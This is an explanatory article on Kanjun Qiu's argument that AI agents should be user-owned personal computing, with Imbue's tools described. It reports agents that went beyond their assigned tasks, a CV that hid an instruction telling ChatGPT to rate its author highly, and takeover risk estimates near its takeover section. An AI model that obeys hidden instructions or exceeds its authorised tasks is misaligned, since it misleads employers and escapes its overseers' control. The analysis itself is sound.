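# Kanjun Qiu's case for AI agents as personal computing that extends human agency

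## Who Kanjun Qiu is and where the personal computer comparison comes from

Kanjun Qiu is co-founder and chief executive of Imbue, an AI company in San Francisco. She argues that AI agents should become a new kind of personal computer. Each person would own and direct the software and be able to change it, instead of renting a service that a large company runs.

An AI agent usually means software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as booking a flight, where a chatbot would only describe the available ones. In *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, Qiu (2025) uses the word more broadly, counting the algorithms that choose what a social media feed shows as basic agents too. By that definition, most people with a phone already use several agents.

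Human agency is a person's ability to make and carry out decisions about their own life. In *A more radical Imbue* (Imbue, 2026), Josh Albrecht, Imbue's other founder and its chief technology officer, described the company's purpose in these terms, as giving each person "more ability to author their lives". Personal computing is computing that an individual owns and directs, rather than a share of a central machine or a subscription to somebody else's. Agents that make more decisions may leave their users making fewer, and much of Qiu's case is about how to prevent that.

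### From sewn circuits to an AI lab

Qiu studied electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and helped pay her way by building and running high-frequency trading algorithms, according to Konrad and Cai in *AI research lab Imbue nabs $200 million to build AI ‘agents’*, a Forbes article from September 2023. As a master's student she joined the High-Low Tech group at the MIT Media Lab, where she made circuit boards that people can sew into clothing, as a way to teach computing through craft. In Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, a podcast interview from October 2023, she explained that many girls enjoyed maths until about sixth grade and then decided they were not the type of person who programs, but still saw themselves as people who make things by hand. Buechley and Qiu (2014) turned the idea of teaching computing through craft into a book, *Sew Electric*. Qiu says her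 wish to make computing more accessible began in those years, and in Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human-centered*, an interview from early 2025, she called Imbue "another variation on how to do that".

After MIT, she joined the file-storage company Dropbox, first in business operations and then as chief of staff to its chief executive, Drew Houston, while the company grew from 300 to 1,200 people. Albrecht then recruited her to Ember, a virtual reality hardware venture that failed early. Their second company together, Sourceress, lasted longer. It used machine learning to find people who might suit a job they had not applied for, and then emailed them. Language models could not yet write the emails, so a team of human writers did much of that work.

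Sourceress reached millions of dollars in sales, but its customers left once they had filled their vacancies. Qiu and Albrecht closed the company in late 2020 and returned about $4 million to investors. She has since described the product as "maybe an AI agent in a lot of ways", and she learned from it that trust was a problem. Hiring managers had to believe that the system had picked each candidate for a good reason, and by her own account they never fully did.

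The two founders started Generally Intelligent in 2021. Qiu knew Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the first two names on the paper about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and she had concluded that such models would become powerful as they grew. But the lab began with Avalon, a simulated world in which agents learned by trial and error to collect rewards. The agents learned to climb hand over hand and to open doors with several switches and a lever, but they did not learn to plan, and nobody could easily find out why an agent had done what it did. Qiu told Latent Space that, as a user, she would want "much more control over what that agent is doing". The team switched to agents that reason in ordinary language, so that a person can read their reasoning and interrupt it.

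### The 1960s, Xerox PARC and the mouse

By September 2023, Konrad and Cai reported, Qiu wanted the lab to do for AI agents what Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto, had done for the personal computer. Her fullest account of the comparison is in an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, whose transcript appears as Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025).

In Qiu's account, people in the 1960s were excited about very large computers and expected everyone to share time on them through terminals. Then a small group at PARC invented the mouse, the graphical interface, windows, files and folders. These let people understand what a computer was doing and use one for their own purposes, and personal computing followed. She says AI today is at the terminal stage, with a few companies holding enormous models and everyone else connecting to them. Agents still lack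 an equivalent of windows and folders that would let ordinary people direct them and alter the software around them. In the Masters of Scale interview, she added that people dismissed the first personal computers as toys, and that the real power of those machines came from what their owners figured out how to do with them.

Qiu's outline of the history is fair. Time-sharing was a serious vision of the future. In 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day reach people as a public utility, like the telephone. Qiu says the machines were supercomputers, but they were mostly ordinary mainframes. Other details also need correcting, and some of the corrections affect her argument.

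Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), not Xerox PARC, built the first mouse in 1964. The group demonstrated it in San Francisco in December 1968, together with on-screen windows and linked documents. Xerox opened PARC in 1970, so the "late 60s" work that Qiu credits to it on Decoder cannot have happened there. Engelbart's system also ran on a time-shared computer, the kind of machine that Qiu contrasts with the personal computer. Files are older than the mouse, since users of MIT's time-sharing system were storing them in the early 1960s. PARC's own contribution was still large. Its researchers put the mouse, a high-resolution screen, overlapping windows and eventually the picture of a desktop with folders on machines meant for one person, starting with the Alto in 1973.

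A bigger difficulty is that people owned personal computers before the machines were easy to use. Cheap microprocessors made possible the Altair of 1975 and the Apple II of 1977, which put computers in people's homes with no mouse and no graphical desktop. Xerox never sold the Alto as a commercial product, and PARC's style of interface reached a mass market only with Apple's Macintosh in 1984. In the Latent Space interview, Qiu said that computers had to wait for the microchips of the 1970s before they had enough memory, and suggested that agents might be waiting for a similar breakthrough. But the version of the history she tells most often credits only the interface. Whether large AI models can become cheap and small the way chips did is a separate question, and a hard one for her.

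Some computers also became easier to use but harder to modify. An Apple II started up ready for its owner to type in a program. The first Macintosh was far easier to use, but it came in a sealed case with no programming language built in. At PARC, Alan Kay's group had written Smalltalk, a system that users could alter while it ran, but very little of that ability survived in the products that sold. Qiu is therefore right that the PARC inventions let people use computers, but only partly right that they let people modify them. A friendly interface can widen access while the maker keeps control, and she would later have much the same worry about agents.

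Besides the PARC story, she gave Latent Space another parallel, the move from analogue to digital computers. Small errors build up in an analogue machine, but digital circuits can correct them, which made it possible to build large systems on top of those circuits. She thought agents needed a similar step to become dependable.

### From capable agents to controlled ones

Imbue's *Introducing Generally Intelligent* gave the company's first stated goal as "generally capable AI agents with human-like intelligence", for solving problems in the real world. The company, then called Generally Intelligent, announced its new name, Imbue, and $200 million in new funding on 7 September 2023, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Firm Advises Imbue on $200 Million Series B Financing* (2023). The investors included the Astera Institute and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the company was valued at more than $1 billion.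 In the announcement, Imbue officially used the personal computer comparison for the first time, saying that it aimed "to rekindle the dream of the personal computer".

Imbue's approach was to build its own very large models, with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. The founders told Konrad and Cai that the cluster had about as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. They saw reasoning as the main obstacle to useful agents, and their definition of it included coping with uncertainty, changing a failing plan and knowing when to stop and ask. Qiu told Latent Space in October 2023 that Imbue's own agents "don't work", apart from those with tiny jobs such as changing the colour of a button.

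Users would have experienced the rekindled dream mostly as delegation. Qiu complained in 2023 that computers need micromanaging because nothing happens unless a person sits in front of the screen. A capable agent would pay the bills and plan the trip while its owner did something better. When one of the Latent Space hosts asked her when the dream of the personal computer had gone wrong, she went straight to how Imbue trained its models and named no company or business practice that had spoiled it.

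User control was already part of Imbue's pitch. In VentureBeat's *Why the latest $1 billion AI startup doesn't want to beat OpenAI*, also from September 2023, Qiu hoped that each person would one day have their own custom software, and Albrecht said, "The user is the one who's in control." At the time, Qiu also described agents as a way to program a computer in plain language, and she wanted people to be able to inspect and edit an agent's plan. But her reason for inspection was reliability, since an agent might go wrong and its user needed to see where. She does not seem to have worried yet that an agent might work well but serve someone other than its user. When asked about Imbue's business model, she even cited Apple's App Store as the precedent for selling agents to users while letting other developers build on Imbue's models.

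By early 2025 her idea of an agent had changed, and she gave Masters of Scale two reasons. The practical reason was that people found a general-purpose assistant hard to use, because they could not tell what to trust it with and delegating is difficult even between humans. The other was a broader unease about where powerful AI was taking people. She said an assistant is "somebody else's thing", while a home is a place where the owner can knock down a wall. She had come to think "agent" was the wrong word.

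Qiu's essay of May 2025 gives only the second reason, and states it more sharply. Qiu writes that Imbue at first assumed that agents which automate computer tasks would spread power by themselves, but over time saw that "AI agent builders control the algorithms that make decisions about their users' lives". Those builders may have different aims from their users, and may, for instance, steer them towards products that advertisers have paid to promote. This argument doesn't depend on the essay's history of the company, which is a little too tidy. Qiu, a founder, wrote it after the fact and leaves out that people had struggled to use the earlier kind of agent. Qiu also writes that Imbue began in 2021 with the aim of keeping humans "at the helm", a different emphasis from the lab's first statement of its goal.

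The goal had moved from giving people capable agents to giving them control over agents, which changed what counts as success. By the standard of 2023, an agent that books flights succeeds if it understands the request, compares the fares and buys the right ticket without supervision. Suppose its maker takes a commission from one airline, and the agent favours that airline whenever two fares are close. The agent is no less capable, and a better model would only make the favouritism harder to notice. Training on 10,000 H100s does not fix this. The traveller has to be able to see the rule and change it, or switch to an agent with a different rule. The work therefore moved away from ever larger models and towards tools for making and altering software, along with laws to protect the people who use them.

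On The Verge's Decoder in October 2025, Qiu distinguished empowerment from control. She called OpenAI's new tools for building agents "super empowering", but said that whatever people built with them would run on OpenAI's servers and under OpenAI's rules. Two years earlier she had used the App Store as an example of how Imbue might do business. Now she compared ChatGPT, which had just begun to host other companies' apps, to Apple's iOS as a warning. Apple had recently banned Imbue when the company tried to register its own Mac app, and Imbue had needed several days and some contacts inside Apple to undo the ban.

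The language has hardened since. In remarks opening an event at Imbue's office, which the company published on 11 April 2026, Qiu said it was building towards an open agent ecosystem "to combat monopoly power in tech". She also set a goal of increasing the percentage of people in the world who can use agents that they own and that are fully aligned to them. In 2023, the company had measured its progress by its models' performance on internal reasoning tests.

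## The argument that agents give power to whoever controls them

According to Imbue's *The AI paradox*, the abstract of her talk at the 2024 Progress Conference, Qiu planned to ask whether progress needs decentralisation and to examine how large, centralised AI systems limit technology's ability to spread economic power. In her May 2025 essay, she wrote that "the core challenge of AI lies in managing how it shifts power". By 2025 she also feared that most people would "quietly become less free".

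Ordinary software automates fixed routines and carries messages. An AI system can also interpret a great deal of information and act on it, abilities that Qiu calls "literal sources of power" in Imbue's Decoder transcript. She argues that by default this power goes to whoever builds and owns the system, since they decide what it aims for, what it records and who may use it. They also need to make money, so their aims can differ from the user's. Qiu blames the incentives, saying that "people are not bad, incentives are bad". An agent built on those incentives can steer the person it appears to serve. She writes that it might push sponsored products, seek access to private data because the data is worth money, or play on its user's emotions to keep them engaged.

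Her main evidence is the social media feed, which she calls "the first AI agent" and, "in a way", a runaway one. In *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, an Imbue podcast conversation with Matt Boulos, the company's head of policy, she explained that the ranking algorithm chooses what a person sees. This changes their picture of the world, sometimes improving it and sometimes distorting it. The person can't find out why a post appeared, and can only vote it up or down and hope that helps.

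The feed is good evidence that a company can steer millions of people through software they chose to use, but it is weaker evidence about agents. Advertisers pay for most feeds, so the companies behind them need users' attention, while a company that charges its users a monthly fee has more reason to finish the job quickly. Qiu replies that users can become locked in, borrowing the writer Cory Doctorow's account of "enshittification", in which a platform starts out useful and treats its users worse once they can't easily leave. That could happen with a paid agent too, particularly one that holds years of its owner's data, but Qiu presents it as a forecast, writing that agents "might" do these things.

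Lock-in is also why Qiu distinguished empowerment from control when she discussed OpenAI's agent tools. Developers who build with them can reach a billion users, by her estimate, but must keep paying OpenAI's fees to do so. Someone can therefore become more capable and more dependent at the same time, and a list of new features will show only the added capability.

She applies the distinction less strictly to Boulos. He photographs his meals, asks a language model to count the calories, and then negotiates with it so that he can eat more. Its mistakes only irritate him, because he still decides what to eat. Qiu said that he controlled this system, and that it would be controlling him if it determined what he could eat. She added that letting people modify software is only a means to the end that "software should not control me, ever". Boulos didn't name the model, but if it was a commercial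 chatbot, it ran on a company's servers under that company's rules, which was her complaint about OpenAI's tools. Qiu uses "control" both for having the final say over a decision and for owning the system behind it. A person can have either without the other, and her case for ownership is strongest where people who don't own the system would eventually lose the final say.

### Four ways to lose power

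In the same conversation, Qiu sorts the dangers of AI into four groups according to how each one moves power.

Qiu begins with bad actors. AI makes people who want to do damage more capable, including some who could not have done it before. She includes terrorists, authoritarian governments, and AI systems that take over and dominate humans, since in each case an actor that means harm has gained power. She groups them because the same remedies may work against several of them.

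Agents could also shift power from labour to capital, meaning from people who work for wages to people who own what produces things. Boulos used his laptop as an example. Today he brings most of the value to his job and the laptop brings a little. If the laptop comes to matter more than he does, the important question is who owns it. Qiu pointed out that in theory his employer does, so he might not get paid at all. Owners can then use AI to produce more capital, which buys more AI.

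Qiu thinks the political effect may be as serious as the lost wages. Governments that depend on their people's taxes have a reason to treat them well, and she contrasts these with states that depend on oil and gas, such as Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway struck oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so existing institutions must also matter a good deal. Ball (2026) develops the same fear more fully in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening post of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. Rulers have always needed taxpayers and the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. Autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres could together remove all those needs, even if people still voted.

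Qiu uses the term resistibility, which she credits to Boulos, for how well people can resist laws or automated systems that do not serve them. A soldier refusing an order is an extreme case. She rates resistibility as fairly high in the United States, because the civil rights movement broke unjust laws and got them changed, and very low in China because of its surveillance. She considers it already low in digital life. People can turn off notifications, but they have little power over how a feed works, and soon they may face other people's agents that phone them constantly or talk them into handing over data.

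Hiring shows low resistibility in practice. On Decoder, Hayden Field described a job applicant who had hidden an instruction in his CV telling ChatGPT to rate him as exceptionally well qualified. Qiu, who had once built a recruiting system, said that people will try to game a black box when they have no way to appeal. She also noted that automated video interviews save time only for the employer, which can interview thousands of people at almost no extra cost while each applicant still has to sit through every interview. Boulos gave the example of a warehouse where a machine monitors every movement and docks a worker's pay for scratching their nose. He said that most labour law assumes a human boss, so nobody thought to write a rule against that.

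The last danger is that powerlessness harms people psychologically. Boulos calls this "psychic damage", and Qiu describes it as learned helplessness, in which people who can't change their circumstances lose confidence in what they could do. As evidence, she cites the economist Lisa Kahn's finding that people who graduate from college in a recession earn less "for the rest of their lives". Kahn's study covered only white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, and followed them for about the first two decades of their careers. Those who graduated in a recession earned less throughout that period, but a bad first job could explain this without any loss of confidence. This part of Qiu's argument is plausible but has the least evidence behind it.

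### Lawless spaces, and abundance without liberty

Boulos explains the lack of protection with the idea of lawless spaces. He asks listeners to imagine a part of town where the police don't go. At first it is exciting and free, like the early internet. Then a bank opens a branch there, and a customer who walks out with a bag of coins is attacked and robbed. Qiu also used the idea on Decoder. She granted that such places are good for trying things out, but objected that the victim has no recourse.

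Boulos thinks people tolerate this online largely because they can't see it. If a stranger stood beside a restaurant table writing down the conversation, the diners would throw him out. Qiu extended the example to five people following everyone around, logging their lives and changing things based on the notes. She finds it odd that companies in the digital world log everything by default and process the data however they like, while users see none of it. Boulos added that the situation also lasts because lawless spaces are very lucrative.

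"Lawless" is an exaggeration. Qiu says that some discrimination laws cover decisions by algorithms, and European data protection law restricts decisions that rely on automation alone. These places also have many rules written by their owners. Boulos made that point by drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued around 2000 that computer code would come to regulate people much as law does. A website's code determines what a visitor can do, though no parliament voted on it. Because somebody is in charge, this is more worrying than a space with no rules, and it fits Qiu's argument better.

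Qiu and Boulos differ a little on the remedy. Qiu suspects that technology shapes government. She mentioned a theory that armoured knights, who were expensive to equip and train, kept power in few hands, and that muskets helped to bring about democracy by making ordinary people matter. AI might concentrate power or spread it, depending on how people build it. Boulos answered that a society can forbid something even when technology makes it tempting. Qiu conceded that this "argues against my argument", and has since held that both better-designed tools and better laws are necessary. She says people lack "legibility" and "levers", meaning that they can't see how a system reaches a decision and have no means of changing it.

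This is also why Qiu does not think abundance is enough, by which she means people having food, housing and access to knowledge. She compares the future that many technologists promise to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after passive, childlike people, and to being a "permanent undergrad", free to be curious but not yet managing a life. People could have everything they need and still be unable to change the institutions that run their lives. Whoever provided for them could also change the terms, and they would have nothing to bargain with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) raises an objection similar to Qiu's, that this would make the AIs parents and the humans their children.

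Boulos doubts that the abundance will arrive, because he expects extreme concentration of wealth and does not want to depend on the kindness of the very rich. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between positive liberty, the ability to realise one's potential, and negative liberty, freedom from interference. Qiu's own version of this is "deep enablement and deep protection". She thinks the only stable arrangement in the long run is for everybody to own something that produces for them, much as a small business owner does, but she says she is not sure how to get there.

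Robert Wright, the author and journalist, pressed Qiu on these futures in January 2025. *Human Agency vs "Agentic" AI* (Wright, 2025) opens with worries about a "Wall-E world", then moves on to building human-centric agents, how far off truly agentic AI is, "the road to AI serfdom", and whether the AI revolution calls for a psychological revolution. Bloggingheads.tv (2025) billed the episode as being about near-term futures worth worrying about. Serfdom is a useful comparison for Qiu's point because a serf might have land to work and enough to eat but still not be free to leave.

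### Attackers would have agents too

An agent that obeys only its owner will also obey an owner who wants to break into a hospital's computers. Qiu wants to remove companies' control over people's agents, but a company with that control would sometimes refuse such requests.

This is already a practical problem. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security teams had developed software that automates the steps of a break-in so that they could test their own defences. Attackers were combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that companies run as a service. The tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little.

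The report describes attackers abusing closed models as well as open ones, so it does not show that open models are the whole problem. But a company can shut down a resold account when it finds one, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It sounded more alarmed in December, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models, the most capable ones, was changing the risks for every organisation.

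Qiu offers two remedies for bad actors. One is to keep power away from them, for instance through safety research or "know your customer" laws, which make a provider check who is using its service. This remedy becomes less effective as people own their agents more completely, because someone who runs their own model on their own computer has no provider to check them. The check could instead happen when they obtain the model or the chips, but that would bring back a gatekeeper.

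Her other remedy, making society more resilient, fits her vision much better. Her examples are closer monitoring of who is making biological material, and a universal antiviral drug, which would remove a whole class of threats but does not exist. The essay adds personal agents that filter out spam and other unwanted messages. The NCSC's advice about basic security also supports this approach. But Martin also reports a warning from David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. Resilience works well against scams, because people can absorb some failures and learn from them, but it is a poor defence against an attack that only has to succeed once.

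Ball tries to draw the line between these cases. The post appears on OpenAI's website, with a note that it gives the author's views and not the company's position. Ball argues for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, and rejects both rule by an oligopoly and "the most radical decentralization of power imaginable". Ball thinks people should have broad access to their tools and control over almost all aspects of them. A small class of serious risks needs collective action, in Ball's view, but that action should be as narrow as possible. Ball also argues that if an AI system's action could seriously harm a bystander or their property, it should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

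Ball does not mention Qiu, and the radical in that description does not match her, since she lists bad actors first among her four problems. She told Decoder that she wanted to "flatten the power dynamics", but mainly by giving more to people who have little. The bystander rule fills a gap in her account. While discussing the calorie counter, she said people should want more systems that they control and that affect them, and that "ideally don't affect other people too much". But useful agents will constantly affect other people, by sending emails, haggling over prices and competing for the last appointment. If those people have a right to legibility and levers against a company's agent, they presumably have the same right against a neighbour's agent, which limits how far its owner alone can decide what it does.

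### If nobody controls the agent

Every case in the argument so far has had a human or a company in control. Even the "runaway" feed was beyond only its users' control, and it still earned money for its owner. Boulos says autonomous systems act "for a purpose, for an owner, a controller". One of his examples is war, where he says AI systems already choose targets because people built them to. He accuses the AI safety community of "a great disservice" for dwelling on runaway systems, which he calls an "incredibly low probability event" whose dynamics nobody yet knows.

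Paul Christiano disagrees about the probability. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the training of AI models on human feedback, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and close to 50% within three years if the AI labs fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

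These numbers are one expert's judgement, and other experts would give lower ones. But Boulos's reason for dismissing the risk is weak, because a system built for its owner's purpose can still do something else. Ball mentions an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries. Although this was far from a takeover, the agents' operators had neither expected nor authorised it.

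If people can't control superintelligent agents, owning one offers less protection than Qiu hopes. *Control Inversion*, an essay covered in the newsletter Import AI (2025), predicts in its subtitle that such agents "would absorb power, not grant it". On that view, neither an agent's owner nor the company that made it controls it. Making its reasoning visible would help only while people could still follow the reasoning and act on it. Christiano said in an interview, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. Yet *Control Inversion* also criticises "a handful of powerful corporations rolling the dice with all our future", which is close to Qiu's complaint. If a few companies are racing to build something that none of them can control, concentrated power and loss of control can be parts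 of the same danger.

The claim that takeover is improbable is Boulos's, not Qiu's. When he made it, she neither endorsed nor disputed it, but turned to how a manager can encode their power in a system. She considers takeover a real problem in which the AI system is the bad actor, though she gave no probability for it, and she wants to keep power from such systems partly through safety research. She also thinks that people already discuss bad actors a great deal, and that they are "just one category" of four. Just before Boulos's remark, she had said that this might be the first time "a technology is its own power in a way", which allows for Christiano's worry more than Boulos's claim does.

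Her real disagreement with Christiano may be over how much time society has to adapt. She told Boulos that programming would probably be automated within ten years, and that she could imagine all jobs going within fifty. She hopes that tools that keep workers useful for longer will slow the change enough for laws and morals to catch up. Christiano sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, which would leave almost no time for laws and morals to adjust. Qiu's own expectations are unclear, because one chapter of the Wright conversation is titled "Kanjun: Takeoff has already begun", and takeoff usually means a period when AI progress speeds itself up.

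Treating a takeover like terrorism also obscures a drawback of her own proposal. Society can try to stop terrorists from getting dangerous tools, but a misaligned agent might already have its owner's passwords, money and trust, because a personal agent needs them to be useful. Keeping power from AI systems would then mean limiting what people may hand over to agents they own.

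## How a user would inspect, direct and change an agent

Qiu sees an AI agent as an advanced software tool that lets people who can't code customise their own digital space, according to *What if you could customize your laptop however you like?*, a short World Economic Forum video about her view. Most people picture an agent as a robot assistant that runs errands, a picture she thinks is wrong, disempowering and possibly dangerous.

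An assistant that clears an inbox today has to clear it again tomorrow, by its own judgement. Someone who instead uses an agent to program the inbox gets a rule, such as "put messages from my daughter's school at the top", which they can read, keep and change. Programming suits routines better than one-off errands, and Qiu still wants agents to handle errands, so her designs have to cover both agents that act for the user and software that the user reshapes.

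### Reading and branching an agent's work

Imbue's agents reason in ordinary language so that people can follow them. Qiu told Latent Space that she wanted models to learn a strategy for when they are confused, which is to go back to the original claim, ask what evidence there is for it, and check whether the evidence supports it. A user who can read those steps may be able to find the one that went wrong.

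Reading what an agent has done is of little use if the user can't intervene. Imbue had built an internal interface that let Qiu see an agent's actions, edit its instructions or plan, and "fork" it, which means copying it at some point and sending the copy down another path. She said this felt like collaborating with the agent, which would otherwise be a black box.

Forking later became a feature of Sculptor, Imbue's app for building software with several coding agents at once. Qiu described it in Imbue's *Malleable software and human agency*, a podcast conversation with Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion. Sculptor takes a snapshot of an agent, including everything in its working context, and starts several new attempts from there. Qiu's reason was that an agent's bad idea stays in the conversation and is hard to argue away, so it is easier to return to the point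 before it appeared.

Litt thinks working with AI is essentially a problem of version control, software that lets programmers try a change, review it, and accept or discard it. He thinks programmers adopted AI quickly partly because they already had such tools. Most other work has no tools as good, and forking an agent can't undo actions such as sending an email or buying a ticket.

### Knowing when to ask

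Qiu wants an agent to pursue its user's goals and nobody else's, but users rarely state their goals in full. In her Latent Space example of an agent about to book a flight, she said it shouldn't ask questions all the time but should ask when the risk is high, so it has to judge how certain it is about the booking. An agent that knows the dates but not whether its user would accept a 5 a.m. departure should ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket, though it can probably choose the seat itself.

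Qiu complained to Litt that AI research tools begin by asking her to clarify her request, and that her answer to everything is "yes to all". She would rather see a result and say which parts she wants more of. Litt imagined an agent that prepares a hundred different to-do apps in advance, so that a person could look at them and choose. That would work well for drafts and itineraries, which are easy to discard, but an agent would still need to ask before making a purchase.

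In a San Francisco talk summarized in Imbue's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2025), Albrecht also argued that entirely hands-off systems often make for a poor experience. He said engineers and experts should keep guiding or checking what the AI produces.

### Changing software while using it

Qiu's phrase "modifying at the point of use" means changing a program at the moment it gets in the way. Her example in Imbue's Decoder transcript is a doctor who has to fill in many fields in a medical records system that doesn't suit the work, a frustration she connects with burnout. In the future she describes, the doctor would tell an agent what to change, and the agent would rewrite that part of the software. A doctor who mostly treats diabetes might ask for the last three blood sugar results at the top of the screen.

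Researchers call such software malleable. Litt became interested in it while working at an education company that served thousands of schools. Teachers exported the company's data and rebuilt its reports in Excel, sometimes only to change a colour or a word that had caused trouble locally. Their versions were ugly and buggy but did exactly what they wanted. Later, at the research lab Ink & Switch, he worked on Patchwork, which let users edit their tools while using them. The team found that someone who spots a problem may have five minutes to fix it but not an hour, so AI has to write the code. They also found that people who share a tool will keep breaking it for each other unless they can experiment on separate copies and merge the good changes later.

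The doctor's case is harder than the teacher's, because other people rely on a medical record. In a small example from Litt, one to-do app lets several people take on a task, while another can display only one name, so someone using the second app may not realise that a colleague is already doing the job. In a hospital, the missing detail could be an allergy. The doctor can safely rearrange her own screen, but she can't decide alone what the system records. Litt said that shared software in general "can't let us be infinitely individualistic".

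Updates are also difficult, because when the maker fixes a fault, somebody has to fit the fix into every modified copy. Some companies employ teams for this. Litt would have users add layers on top of the core and leave the core alone. Qiu suggested that AI could rewrite even the core while automated tests check that everything still works, though she admitted that Imbue's own tests don't capture everything its software does. Litt said that nobody mistakes a balsa-wood model for the Golden Gate Bridge, but that it is hard to tell flimsy software from solid software. Imbue has tried a "report card" for code, and Qiu said it is really hard to decide what to put on it.

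### Who automates the work

Qiu wants people to automate parts of their own jobs, as she does with small scripts and agents. She calls this bottom-up automation. In her conversation with Boulos, published by Imbue, she imagined two ways of selling the same technology to a chief executive. If told that it will replace workers, the executive starts measuring what they do and automates whatever the measurements capture. If told that it will teach workers to automate their own tasks, the executive gives the technology to them.

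The company that makes the product faces a similar choice earlier, between building for the buyer, who wants fewer people on the payroll, and building for the user, who wants to get better at the job. Qiu's favourite example of a tool for users is the spreadsheet, because people can see the whole system while they build it and learn as they go. She would judge such tools by how capable people become, since measuring output alone could easily favour an agent over a person.

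Boulos doubted that anyone knows which approach makes a large company more money. Qiu thought it would depend on whether people or AI systems are better at spotting opportunities, and that people have an advantage because an AI system is "not in my head". That advantage looks fragile, because a personal agent with access to its owner's email, calendar and files will have much of the information in the owner's head. Employees also don't usually sign the contracts for the tools they use. If an employee automates half of her job with tools that her employer owns, the employer can keep the automation and cut her hours. Qiu conceded that bottom-up automation "doesn't solve the full problem".

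### Filtering a feed with Bouncer

Imbue's clearest working example for ordinary users is Bouncer, a browser extension and iPhone app that hides unwanted posts on X. Millan Philipose, who introduced it in Imbue's *Bouncer* in April 2026, had stopped using X's recommended feed because it kept making him angry. But he missed the posts about local politics and the events where he had made friends, and wanted a way to see those without the rest.

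Suppose a user wants election news without the rage. She opens Imbue's extension *Bouncer* and types "rage politics", a sample rule from its documentation. Bouncer sends the text and images of each new post on the page to an AI model, which decides whether the post matches her rule and gives a reason. Matching posts fade from the screen and go into a list. There she might find a post giving the date of a candidates' debate. She can read why Bouncer hid it and restore it with one click.

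If an annoying post gets through, she clicks a bin icon. Bouncer suggests three reasons why she may dislike the post, and hides similar posts once she picks one. She can catch both kinds of mistake, because she sees unwanted posts in her feed and can check the list for any that were wrongly hidden. She can also choose which model filters the posts. The default runs on Imbue's servers, but she can switch to a commercial model or a small one on her own device.

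In November 2026 the Chrome Web Store page for Imbue's *Bouncer* listed 10,000 users. According to the page, X's recommendations will adapt "within hours" to what a user no longer looks at. Philipose's post had estimated a day or two. Users can't check either figure because X's ranking is hidden. Bouncer lets them see and change the filter but not the feed underneath, and it can't show them posts that X never offered.

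Some rules are also beyond the model's abilities. Many users typed "AI slop", hoping to remove posts that AI had written. Imbue's *Bouncer 2.0* (2026) explains that a general language model given this instruction mostly fails and often flags human writing by mistake. The clear rule and the reason shown for each decision didn't help users much, because readers usually can't tell whether AI wrote a post either.

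Imbue's engineers solved the problem by training a separate detector on 28,000 human texts and on AI-edited and AI-written ones. In Imbue's tests, it correctly distinguished human from AI text 99.8% of the time. When AI-edited text was added as a third category, its accuracy was 91.7%, and a smaller version that runs on an iPhone was 88.2% accurate. But the detector scores how much AI contributed to a text without giving the user any reasoning to follow, so the filter became more accurate but harder for users to understand. The improvement also came from the company rather than from users changing their rules. Imbue published the training code, which helps those who can read it.

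### Imbue's other tools

Most of the company's other tools are for people who already program. The table draws on AI Engineer's August 2026 company profile, *Imbue*; the launch dates in Product Hunt's *Imbue*; and Imbue's home page as of November.

| Tool | What a user can see or change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sculptor | The work of several coding agents running in parallel, and the code they produce | Available for macOS and Linux |
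| Studio | Few public details; the slogan is "Reimagine your personal computer" | Waitlist |
| Cloud in a Bottle | Where personal and open-source software runs, since users can host it themselves | Available |
| Latchkey | The credentials that agents on a person's own computer use to reach other services | Available since March 2026, through typed commands |
| Vet | Mistakes that coding agents have made | Available to developers |

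Sculptor comes closest to Qiu's idea of a tool that teaches. Its agents work in containers, sealed-off spaces where they can't accidentally delete the user's files. A "pairing mode" copies their work to the user's machine so that the user and the agents can both edit it. A test feature called Suggestions proposes improvements to the code. Qiu told Litt that some users had learned from it not to leave an API key, a kind of password for software, where anyone could read it.

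Hosting your own software is still a chore. Imbue's *OpenHost*, a page for a self-hosting system, estimates 15 to 20 minutes of setup for someone who already has a web domain and a security certificate. Everyone else can rent a host from Imbue, which makes them depend on a company again, but they can leave at any time.

None of these tools would let Qiu's doctor change the hospital's records system. Studio, whose slogan is closest to her vision of a new personal computer, is the only one that people can't yet use freely.

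### Whether people want this much control

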